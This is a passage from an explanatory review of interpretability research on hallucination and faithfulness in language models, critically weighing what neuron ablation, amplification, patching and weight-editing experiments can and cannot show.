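The same components were mostly unnecessary for judging whether a claim is true. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about the world, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 6 points or less in four of the five models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78.5% to 47.5%, but zeroing random components had the same effect. These interventions are also far coarser than those on truth neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap consisted of eight whole feed-forward layers, or about 115,000 neurons, whereas Li and colleagues zeroed 37 neurons.

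Feldhus and colleagues then copied the activity of the overlapping neurons from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a verdict prompt that the model would normally answer negatively. On the sentence-pair task, this flipped the verdict to "entailment" in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but in fewer than 5% in each of the other four models. The researchers attribute the failures to the final step, in which the model turns its judgement into one of three labels. The judgement could also take a different form for ratings and labels, although they cite other tests as evidence against this.

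Models may sometimes check an answer by doing little more than comparing two pieces of text. *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that a few attention heads that compare the numbers in a worked solution largely control whether Qwen-2.5-1.5B detects an arithmetic error. A model that relies on such heads could miss an error that appears in both of the places they compare. Used as a grader, it might catch a summary that misstates a figure from the source but miss one that draws an unsupported conclusion.

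Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied why irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked an answer, change the scores that three models give answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding a direction associated with such a cue to the residual stream reproduced the bias on clean answers, and subtracting it restored fair scores on biased ones. Random directions of the same length moved the scores about a tenth as much. The researchers only accepted shifts that left at least 93% of the outputs valid and roughly preserved the ranking of the answers, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation here than for the truth neurons.

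## Which neurons matter when a model must stick to a given document?

A model that checks a summary against its source has to go by the source, even where it remembers something different. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, raises the same problem. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive after a model's training ends, and a user supplies the press release and asks who runs the company. If the model gives the old name, it is unfaithful to the press release, however often that name appeared in its training data.

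In 2024, Shi, Jin and colleagues introduced IRCAN, an early attempt to find the neurons involved. Giving a model the document changes its neurons' activations, and they used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron's change raises the probability of the document's answer. They then amplified the neurons with the highest scores to make models follow the document more often. Later researchers have mostly intervened on larger parts of the model.

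### Suppressing layers linked to memory

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, weakening the parts of the model that seemed to supply remembered answers. They asked LLaMA-3-8B each question five times without any document and kept the questions on which it gave the same answer at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared this answer with a document that contained the right one. If both found a conflict, the answer counted as unfaithful.

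These labels are a little misleading, because the model wasn't given the document when it produced these answers and so couldn't have ignored it. The documents were also accurate, so the comparison is mostly between wrong and right answers from memory, much like the one used to find H-Neurons.

For each layer, the researchers calculated the share of neurons that were active, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

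$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{number of neurons with activation above 0 at token } t}{\text{number of neurons in the layer}}$$

If 4,300 of a layer's 14,336 neurons are above zero on average, $R$ is 0.30. The paper's formula describes older, ungated layers, but LLaMA's layers are gated, so it's unclear whether the count uses the gate alone or the full activation.

Most layers were about equally active on faithful and unfaithful answers, but some in the middle-to-deep part of the model were more active on unfaithful ones. Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3-70B showed the same pattern, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. The mix of questions could explain some of this difference, since two of the six datasets supplied about two-thirds of the faithful answers but less than a third of the unfaithful ones. It can't explain all of it, because the pattern also appeared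 within single datasets.

The researchers then set every activation to zero in the feed-forward networks of the eight layers with the largest difference. This silenced about 115,000 neurons, a quarter of the model's total. The intervention is coarse, and they name finer ones on individual neurons as future work.

In the first causal test, the model's unfaithful answers became steadily less likely as the researchers scaled the eight layers down, and more likely when they amplified those layers by a quarter. If this effect is specific to unfaithful answers, scaling the layers down should not make faithful answers less likely too. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Faithful answers became more likely according to one paragraph, and slightly less likely according to another.

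### What the extra training adds

ParamMute doesn't stop at suppression. The researchers also trained the suppressed model on 32,580 questions with documents, drawn from the training sets of the same six datasets. One part of the training objective rewards the right answer $y$ when the model sees both the question $q$ and the document $c$. The other part is

$$\big[\,\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\,\big]_+$$

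where the brackets replace negative values with zero. This penalty disappears only when the right answer is at least $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely with the document as without it. The researchers raised γ from 1 to 5 during training, so the required ratio rose from about 3 to about 148. A model can reach it by making better use of the document, or by becoming worse at answering from memory.

They tested the result on the questions where the model's memory conflicted with the document. The table gives the average percentage of responses that matched the document's answer and the model's remembered answer:

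| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | Matches document | Matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Eight layers suppressed, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, with eight random layers suppressed | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Training, with attention in the chosen layers suppressed | 68.4 | 6.8 |

The second row is the best evidence of a causal effect, because only the suppression changed. General damage should also have made the model worse at reading the document, but the model gave the document's answer more often.

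Results from the full method, which combines training with suppression, are much weaker evidence about cause. Training alone produced almost the same agreement with the document, and adding suppression reduced the use of memory by only another 0.8 points. On ConFiQA, a benchmark whose documents contain made-up facts, ParamMute raised agreement with the document from 15% (23% in another of the paper's tables) to 70%. But ordinary fine-tuning on questions with documents reached 67%, so nearly all of the gain is possible without intervening on the chosen layers.

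Training also makes it harder to tell whether these layers are special. The researchers appear to have given the same training to the versions with random layers suppressed, so those models could compensate for the loss. The random layers could also include early ones, and suppressing the bottom layers was especially harmful, reducing agreement to 62.3%. A better control would suppress other deep layers and omit the training.

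The chosen layers do more than recall facts. With them suppressed, the ParamMute model solved only 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 64% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Switching the layers back on restored its score to 64%. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that they had suppressed the model's stored knowledge. But GSM8K mainly requires several steps of arithmetic, so the layers seem to contribute to reasoning too. Suppressing ten or more layers also hurt performance on documents.

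### A similar problem with images

A supplied source can also be a picture. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that accept images reason in a way that matches what the images show. It has 3,000 pairs of pictures with small differences, such as a missing object or a changed colour. In one test, a model must say whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5% of the easy pairs and 23% of the hard ones.

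To look for a cause, Lv and colleagues compared the residual stream before and after each attention and feed-forward step. The attention steps changed it by similar amounts whether the reasoning was faithful or not, but the feed-forward steps changed its direction more in unfaithful cases. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward layers override weak visual evidence with learned expectations. That is plausible, but a larger change doesn't show where the new content came from.

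The paper that proposes SAGE also discusses neuron-level activity, but the method scales whole feed-forward outputs. When a layer's attention and feed-forward updates diverge strongly, SAGE multiplies the feed-forward output by 0.9. It also increases attention to the image and favours words that become less likely when it hides the relevant part of the picture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the score for consistent answers from 38.2 to 43.8 and the share of described differences that were real from 29.5% to 33.7%. These results combine all three changes, so they don't isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers, let alone of particular neurons.

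### When a model rejects what the document claims

Larger models aren't necessarily better at sticking to a document. On ConFiQA, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the document's answer 51% of the time, compared with 8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a similar pattern in summaries and attributed part of it to the training meant to make models safe and helpful.

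The dataset consists of 940 pairs of documents written in the style of a research institute's announcement. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the central claim, which agrees with what models generally treat as true in one version and conflicts with it in the other. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if it adds a clearly separate disclaimer. One document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary reported that the study had refuted this claim, even though the prompt instructed it to report only the document's contents.

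All 22 models were less faithful to the conflicting versions. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It was close to zero on questions of politics, morality and unsettled science, where the researchers expected models to have no firm belief. In the Tulu 3 70B model, the gap grew from 4 to 31 points during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. When the researchers trained their own 8-billion-parameter model without safety data, the gap on safety topics fell from 40 to 33 points, so the safety data accounts for only part of that gap.

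The researchers then looked for a cause inside Gemma-3-27B. They took 82 pairs of documents, 55 of them about social bias and the rest about health and science, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each version. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's gave 82 difference vectors. At layer 30, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these vectors. A separate probe was 98.2% accurate at identifying which version the model had been given.

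This comparison is between kinds of document, not between faithful and unfaithful summaries, so the direction could reflect a conflict between a claim and what the model learned in training, or something about the claims themselves, whether or not the model misreports them. Testing whether the direction affects summaries requires interventions.

For the first intervention, the researchers removed the direction from the residual stream. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replaced each vector $x$ with

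$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

They did this for 30 documents on safety topics and counted faithful summaries by matching keywords. The count rose from 18 to 28, as 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful and one of the 18 faithful ones became unfaithful. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers chose the 30 documents for which the two versions produced the most different activity, where removing the difference had the best chance of working. They describe the model's original summaries of all 30 as unfaithful, yet 18 counted as faithful before the intervention, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. When a language model scored the results instead of keyword matching, only 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries became faithful. Zahraei and colleagues therefore present the experiment as proof that the behaviour can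 be changed from inside the model, but don't claim that it would work across all 940 documents. They don't report comparing this with removing another direction.

The second intervention added a multiple of a similar direction at layer 25. Faithful summaries rose from 76 to 93 out of 100, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap. On a smaller set, faithfulness rose with steering strength up to a maximum, then collapsed at about twice the best strength, so the useful range is fairly narrow.

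Zahraei and colleagues call this an "override direction" rather than a faithfulness direction because of the words it promotes. They multiplied the direction at layer 41 by the model's final matrix to get a score for each token. One end favoured "according" and its translations in more than ten languages, while the other favoured words such as "despite", "unfortunately" and "although". The direction seems to separate wording that reports a source from wording that distances the writer from it. This is different from faithfulness, because a model could write "according to the study" and still get the study's conclusion wrong.

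This also makes the keyword scores harder to trust. If the keywords include phrases of attribution or doubt, an intervention that changes those phrases could improve the score without making the summary more accurate. The words also come from layer 41, while the interventions were at layers 30 and 25, and the researchers could not interpret the layer 25 direction. None of these results identifies particular neurons, because many neurons can write to the same direction.

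### Two meanings for one FaithEval score

The two meanings of faithfulness conflict in the part of FaithEval that uses documents with made-up facts. Huang and colleagues count an answer that follows the document as a success. ParamMute raised LLaMA-3-8B's score from 63.6% to 67.4%, which they report as an improvement in faithfulness. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a score of 63.2%, so in this case ParamMute's benefit doesn't come from fine-tuning on documents alone.

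Gao and colleagues count the same answers as over-compliance, or "faithfully hallucinating", although their "compliance rate" here is the benchmark's accuracy score. The two papers share two authors.

Amplifying the H-Neurons generally raised this score, so it made the models more faithful in the strict sense. A developer who silenced these neurons in a retrieval system to reduce hallucinations might make the model rely less on the documents it retrieves.

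General damage is a weaker explanation here than on the other three benchmarks. A model that reads badly should choose among FaithEval's options more randomly, which would lower a score that starts well above guessing. But damage confined to the model's memory could raise the score, because the model would recall less that contradicts the false document.

Neither way of scoring is right for every request, because the model should follow a document when a user asks what it says but question it when a user asks what is true. The H-Neurons might control compliance or, as the replication on Gemma 3 4B suggested, reliance on the prompt's text. Researchers could test this by scaling the neurons up while telling the model to ignore the document. The model should then use the document less if the neurons control compliance, and more if they control reliance on the prompt's text.

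## What follows from an intervention that works, and from one that fails?

Silencing H-Neurons barely changed how often models got facts wrong, while amplifying them made models go along with bad prompts more often. We need an extra premise to conclude from the first result that the neurons play no part in factual errors, or from the second that they are what makes a model comply. In both cases, that premise is often false.

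### When silencing changes nothing

The argument from a failed intervention goes like this:

1. Silencing the neurons left the behaviour unchanged.
2. If the neurons contributed to the behaviour, silencing them would have changed it.
3. Therefore, the neurons don't contribute to the behaviour.

The second premise is false whenever something else can produce the same effect. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 when a question mentions an unfamiliar name, and the model invents an answer if the two activations add up to at least 1.

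| | A + B | Does the model invent an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 2 | Yes |
| A silenced | 1 | Yes |
| B silenced | 1 | Yes |
| Both silenced | 0 | No |

If either of two neurons can sustain a behaviour alone, a researcher who tests one neuron at a time would dismiss both, although together they fully control the behaviour. An L1 probe makes this mistake more likely because it often selects only one of them.

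*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ten transformers trained on a sorting task. Removing a certain set of components one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them all together reduced it by 43.8. Some difference is expected, since removing more of a model usually does more damage. But in one of the ten models, the separate removals slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint removal reduced it from 73% to zero. The separate effects can't add up to that drop unless the components were compensating for one another.

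The same could be true of H-Neurons, since Cavus and colleagues found that most of them had close correlates outside the list. But redundancy is only a possible explanation for a null result until someone tests its prediction that silencing the neurons together with their correlates will change the behaviour. And if B would have served just as well as A, then A may contribute to the behaviour, but the behaviour isn't located there.

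### Later layers that make up for the loss

Later layers can also mask the loss of an earlier component by changing their own output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. It measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the predicted token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let the change affect later layers.

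For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the predicted token than before. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the predicted token's score, and they lowered it less after the replacement. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

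Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several model families compensate for the removal of single attention heads, much as models do for whole attention layers. If a head's direct effect on the score is 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the head's direct effect.

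Some of this "self-repair" is a side effect of rescaling. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. The model rescales the stream before computing its final scores, so whatever remains in it has more effect on those scores. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of "Paris", and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different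 prompts, so researchers can't silence them all from one fixed list.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They weakened the one or two neurons most important to a model's true-or-false verdict and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the change. As the central signal weakened, they opposed the verdict proportionally less and eventually supported it. A true backup switches on only after a failure, so its response would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This may not conflict with the earlier estimate, because the experiment swapped in activations from matched statements, which need not shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one token position,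 so the result may not extend to long answers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single removal can be misleading. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and it relies heavily on three attention heads to supply the name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

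To find such backups, they score each head $u$ by how much its importance grows once the main set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}_u = (\text{effect of removing } u \text{ after removing } S) - (\text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone})$$

This score identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, with similar damage to the model, gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disturbed. In another test, removing the three main heads while holding the heads found by the method at their normal outputs sharply reduced the preference for the right name, which is good evidence that the heads held fixed had been making up for the loss.

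Ahmad and colleagues would describe most of these heads as counterweights rather than dormant backups. On either account, a component can contribute a lot even if removing it changes little. What the neurons normally contribute matters less to a developer who only wants fewer hallucinations, because silencing them is then useful only if it reduces errors.

### When silencing changes the behaviour

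The opposite argument has a similar gap:

1. Silencing the neurons made unfaithful answers rarer.
2. Only silencing neurons that produce unfaithfulness would do that.
3. Therefore, these neurons produce unfaithfulness.

If silencing the selected neurons makes unfaithful answers rarer, any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. Silencing random neurons is an imperfect control for this, because the selected neurons may have larger outputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control in a vision model, comparing the removal of a block with an equally large disturbance, in the same place, that is unrelated to what the block computed. For neurons, researchers could measure how far silencing shifts the layer's output and then shift it equally far in a random direction. If unfaithful answers become just as rare, the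 information in the selected neurons doesn't explain the result.

The neurons may also support fluent writing in general, so intervening on them could make the model's answers shorter or vaguer. Such answers contain fewer claims, which leaves fewer chances to be wrong. Besides checking perplexity, researchers can compare the share of claims that are unsupported rather than the number.

An intervention can also appear to work because the neurons affect the model's confidence rather than its faithfulness. When a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, changing its confidence can change how often wrong answers appear. Repeating the experiment with the model always choosing the most probable token tests for this, because neurons that affect only confidence will then have no effect.

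Silencing the neurons could also make the model refuse more often. Researchers can count refusals, and they can also require an answer to every question. If the model then gives the same wrong answers as before, silencing has changed how often it refuses but not which answers it rates most likely.

Finally, the neurons may only pass on a signal. An early layer might detect that a name is unfamiliar, a neuron in a middle layer might carry that information forward, and later layers might turn it into a guess. Silencing the middle neuron would stop the guess, even though it neither detected the unfamiliar name nor made up the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing the early signal while holding the neuron at its normal value. If the early signal no longer affects the answer, it travels through that neuron. They can also train a probe on the input to the neuron's layer. If the probe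 predicts the error as well as the neuron does, the signal probably arises earlier in the model.

This last explanation is hard to rule out completely, because every neuron computes its activation from the outputs of earlier layers. Whether a behaviour "resides" in some neurons is therefore partly a matter of degree. The most defensible version of the claim is that those neurons combine information that no earlier component had combined.

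### What the knowledge neurons turned out to track

To test the idea that BERT stores facts in a few neurons, Niu and colleagues, in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method used to find those neurons to grammar. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"). The method found one neuron for the singular determiners and another for the plural ones, and it found the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun. By the usual measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

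Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't require one, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar or an item of knowledge. Silencing the neurons shifted probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

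That last number is less damaging than it may seem. BERT had made nearly all of these choices correctly before the intervention, probably often by a wide margin, so even a large change in probability could leave its choice unchanged. A method that finds grammar neurons could also still find real knowledge neurons when applied to facts. But the experiment does undermine the inference that a model stores knowledge in a few neurons because this method found them and silencing them had an effect.

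They also examined ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of a single feed-forward layer. After ROME changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. An intervention can therefore reliably change how a model completes the tested sentence without changing anything we would ordinarily call knowledge.

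Researchers could run a similar check on hallucination neurons by repeating the whole procedure with labels unrelated to truth, such as whether an answer is long or short, and silencing the neurons it finds. If silencing those neurons affected hallucination as much as silencing H-Neurons does, the H-Neurons' effect would not be evidence that they have a special connection with hallucination.

### When amplifying changes the behaviour

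If amplifying some neurons makes a model comply more often, those neurons can cause it to comply. To conclude that it normally complies because of them, we also have to assume that the amplified activations work in the same way as natural ones. They might not, since amplification could produce compliance through a process the model doesn't normally use.

Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all three pushed activations further from their natural values than natural samples are from one another. This happened even when the intervention only shifted activations along the average difference between two groups, and even when the model then behaved as intended. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the model is in a state it would ever reach by itself.

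Researchers can make the inference safer by raising the neurons' activations only to values they reach on ordinary prompts, and by checking that suppressing the neurons has the opposite effect. Showing that natural variation in the activations predicts compliance among prompts of the same kind would also help. Even together, these checks are not enough, since a neuron that only relays the signal would pass all three.

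### Edits that work in the wrong place

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, we would expect that layer to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the normal activity of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to replace the fact with a false one at different layers.

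The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

One objection is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

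They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override what the usual layers supply. On this view, causal tracing may be right about where the model carries the fact, but a successful edit isn't further evidence that it is. They name the knowledge-neuron study among those that rely on successful edits as evidence.

Defenders of neuron studies could reply that silencing only removes what is already in the model, while an edit adds something new, which could enter almost anywhere. This reply is partly convincing. Even when the goal was to erase a fact, the researchers trained new weights to make the right answer less likely, and training can find a way to do that in many places. Setting an activation to zero involves no such search. But the reply is weaker for amplification, and for any study that tries many neuron lists or scaling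 factors and keeps the one that works best.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* searches for the best possible intervention at a given location. It describes a case in which the edits appear to be strong evidence for localisation even though localisation clearly fails. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question about methods for removing unwanted knowledge, many of which change only a chosen part of the model.

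### How a patch can create its own route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain one way an intervention can work in the wrong place. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

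Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in activity from a run in which the input was 5. If we patch only the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. But the patch left the third unit unchanged. It used the variation in the first unit to activate the second, which the network never uses without the patch, so the result misleadingly suggests that the network represents its input along the patched direction.

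They found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer, which they had trained to change the answer, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8%, and patching only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output reduced it by just 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in this test. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction with no direct influence on later components.

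Intervening on a single neuron can produce a similar illusion. Suppose neurons A and B in the same layer always have equal activations and exactly opposite output vectors, so their outputs cancel and the pair never affects the model. Silencing A alone leaves B's output uncancelled and may change the answer. Silencing both, or patching the whole layer, would reveal the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because describing its hidden layer with different axes turns the illusory direction into the genuine one.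 But they argue that in real models, such a change of axes would have to mix separate components.

The two sides disagree mostly about which explanations should be called illusions. Both could accept that if an effect appears when researchers patch one direction but disappears when they patch the whole layer, it is poor evidence that the layer normally carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit, which would explain how ROME can change facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

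### More than one explanation can fit

Even an intervention that passes all these tests may support only one of several good explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. The researchers found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network under intervention. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the number of valid explanations rose dramatically with network size.

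This could apply to hallucination neurons too. If two lists with no neuron in common both predicted and changed the behaviour, each would correctly describe one way to detect and influence it, but neither would be *the* set of hallucination neurons. One response, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers, is to ask only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let us control it. That is a reasonable standard for engineering, but it means giving up the claim that the behaviour is located in a particular set of neurons. The alternative is to require an explanation to meet several criteria at once, which would rule out some candidates but may still leave more than one.

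### How many components to suppress

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, show how much the result of suppression can depend on the length of the list. They studied five models that answer questions about images, using a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. In the hard version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those present.

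To find the relevant components, they added noise to the image and restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time, measuring how far each restoration moved the model towards the right answer. They defined a "grounding pathway" as the blocks that had a larger effect when the model answered correctly, and a "hallucination pathway" as the blocks that had a larger effect when it hallucinated. The hallucination pathway had 6 blocks in InternVL3-8B and 30 in LLaVA-v1.6.

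They then scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway, usually by half. In LLaVA, halving all 30 blocks lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while halving only the 10 strongest reduced the hallucination rate from 5% to 3% without lowering accuracy. The 30 blocks evidently included some that the model needed to answer correctly. With the best settings for each model, hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points.

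The number of blocks doesn't fully explain how well suppression worked. The largest reduction was in Llama-3.2-Vision, which had 20 blocks in its hallucination pathway, more than three times as many as InternVL3-8B. How the influence is spread among the blocks probably matters too. The blocks' effects also overlapped heavily. Restoring a whole pathway at once had, on average, only 32% of the effect found by adding up the individual restorations. A study that tries only one list length could therefore miss a real effect, either because other components compensate or because general damage hides it.

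As a control, the researchers scaled down an equal number of randomly chosen blocks. This slightly increased hallucination in all three models tested, so general damage is a poor explanation for the reductions. They also report that removing the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance, and they call the contrast a double dissociation. This comparison is less fair because they removed the grounding blocks completely but only scaled down the hallucination blocks.

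A bigger problem is that the models may just have become less inclined to say "yes". Every hallucination in this test is a "yes" about an absent object, and the researchers found the two pathways by comparing those answers with correct "no" answers. If LLaVA answered every question with "yes" or "no" and its accuracy stayed the same, then each false "yes" it lost was offset by a new false "no" about an object in the picture. The 2-point improvement is also only eight answers if the rate covers all 400 test questions. Counting false "yes" and false "no" answers separately would show whether suppression made the models better at using the image or only more reluctant to report objects.

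### Matching results to claims

| Result | Claim it supports | Main rival explanation | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing the neurons changes nothing | The behaviour doesn't depend on these neurons alone | Similar neurons do the same job, or later layers compensate | Silence the neurons with their close correlates; hold suspected backups at their normal outputs |
| Silencing a large group has an effect, but silencing each neuron alone does not | The group matters jointly | A larger disturbance does more damage | Disturb the same layers equally strongly in random directions |
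| Silencing makes wrong answers rarer | The neurons affect the error rate | The model has become less fluent, less confident or less willing to answer | Check ordinary text; always take the most probable token; count refusals and require an answer |
| Silencing has an effect that passes those checks | The neurons have a fairly specific effect on the behaviour | They only relay a signal from earlier layers | Train a probe on the layer's input; change the earlier signal while holding the neurons fixed |
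| Amplifying makes the behaviour more common | The model can be driven this way | The change creates a state the model doesn't normally reach | Stay within natural activations; check that suppression has the opposite effect |
| Patching one neuron or direction changes the answer | That neuron or direction can influence the answer | The patch has opened an unused route or broken a cancellation | Patch the whole layer; patch only the part that can affect its output |
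| Editing the weights of a layer changes a fact | The layer can override the fact | The model normally stores the fact elsewhere | Make the same edit in layers where tracing finds little |
| Two different lists work equally well | Each list is enough to influence the behaviour | Both are samples from a larger group | Silence them separately and together, and compare the effects |

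## Is the single neuron the right unit to look for?

Two lists with no neuron in common could work equally well if the signal is a pattern across many neurons and no single neuron matters much. Long before anyone looked for H-Neurons, many researchers already thought that one neuron usually serves several unrelated concepts and that one concept is usually spread over many neurons. Work published in 2026 makes single neurons look much easier to understand, but a neuron with a clear meaning isn't necessarily a neuron for hallucination.

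### How two neurons can represent three concepts

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Suppose a model uses two neurons for three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Songs | −0.5 | −0.87 |

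A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A text about cars scores 1 for cars and −0.5 for dogs and songs, so a layer that ignores negative scores detects only cars. If a text is about both dogs and cars, the two neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and dogs and cars each score only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

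Silencing neuron 2 would leave the model able to recognise dogs but unable to tell cars from songs. A researcher who found this neuron by comparing texts about cars with texts about dogs might call it a car neuron, and would not expect silencing it to impair the model's recognition of songs.

### Directions and autoencoder features

If models work like this, it makes more sense to look for directions than for neurons. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes the idea as a sum of fixed directions, one for each concept, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The "override direction" in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* is one such direction, found in the residual stream.

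Neurons still matter on this view, because they write to the directions. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, a feed-forward layer adds $\sum_j z_j\,(w_j \cdot u)$ along it. Suppose 500 neurons each contribute 0.02, for a total of 10. Each might predict hallucination fairly well, but silencing 35 would remove only 7% of the signal. This would also explain why most of the H-Neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined had close correlates outside the list.

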